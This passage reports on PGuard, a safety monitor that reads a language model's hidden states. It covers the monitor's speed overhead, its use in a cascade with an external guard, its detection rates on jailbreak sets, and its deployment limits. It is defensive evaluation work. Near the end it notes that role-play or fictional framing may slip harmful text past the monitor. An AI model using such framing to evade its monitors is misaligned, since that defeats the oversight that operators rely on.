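*PGuard* reports an overhead of 0.82 to 2.26%, measured as lost throughput (tokens generated per second). For a 600-token response that normally takes 12 seconds, even a 2.4% increase in the time per token adds less than 0.3 seconds.

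Lin, Wu and colleagues ran the model on four L20Z graphics cards with SGLang. They sent 256 requests, eight at a time, with prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and responses of 512 tokens. For each setting, they alternated four rounds with and without the guard. Small differences are not reliable. One smaller model appeared to run 0.88% faster with the stateless guard, and two measurements of the recurrent version on the largest model under the same load showed losses of 1.65% and 0.92%.

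The test may miss some of the slowdown on a busier service. The versions with memory need extra working space, so the developers lowered the share of each card's memory reserved for the model and its stored results from 90% to 80%. They did the same for the unguarded model, so the comparison leaves out any slowdown caused by the smaller share. This probably makes little difference with only eight requests at a time. In a separate test at full load, the recurrent version raised the cost of serving text by 3.6%.

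Another native guard has a similar overhead. *AERIC* (2026) found that a monitor reading Qwen3-8B's hidden states raised the average time per response from 1,209 to 1,238 milliseconds, or 2.4%. The test used only 32 harmful prompts and capped answers at 64 tokens, but the monitor didn't halt any responses, so early stopping didn't lower the average.

### Sending flagged responses to an external guard

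Lin, Wu and colleagues also tested PGuard as the first stage of a cascade, followed by YuFeng-XGuard, an external guard that can reason in writing before it gives a verdict. On Alpaca, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses. YuFeng-XGuard confirmed about a quarter of those, so the cascade blocked 0.056% of responses, or 16 in total.

The external guard therefore had to read only about one response in 465. A general chat service would probably send it a much larger share, because Alpaca's requests are mild. On WildChat, the versions of PGuard for the two smaller models flagged 4.4% to 5.4% of responses, at least 20 times the rate on Alpaca. Those rates are close to the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates.

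On a set of jailbreak attempts, the second check raised precision on responses from 95% to 100%. Recall stayed at 86.36%, because the second check in a cascade cannot raise it. The sample seems to have been very small, since the percentages fit 22 harmful responses, of which PGuard caught 19, and one false alarm, which the second check removed. *PGuard* leaves the operator to decide whether users keep receiving text while the external guard reasons.

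### Access to the model, and a new guard for each one

An operator needs access to the model's hidden states during generation to use a native guard. A company that buys responses from a closed model through an API receives only text, so it must rely on the provider's guard or run an external one. Even with an open model, the operator needs serving software that can pass the hidden states to the guard. PGuard works with SGLang, and support for vLLM, another widely used serving program, is still in development.

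Like Anthropic's probes, PGuard needs new training for each model. The developers must choose the layers again and retrain the module, even if the new model belongs to the same family. NExT-Guard avoids that training but needs a suitable autoencoder for the model whose hidden states it uses, and the operator has to select features again. If it runs on the finished-output Qwen3Guard, it can check text from any model, but then it is an external guard and the operator has to run a second language model.

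Lin, Wu and colleagues suggest that role-play and fictional framing may let a model write harmful text without producing a clear sign of danger in the layers PGuard reads. They tested only fixed sets of jailbreaks, not attacks adapted to what the guard caught.
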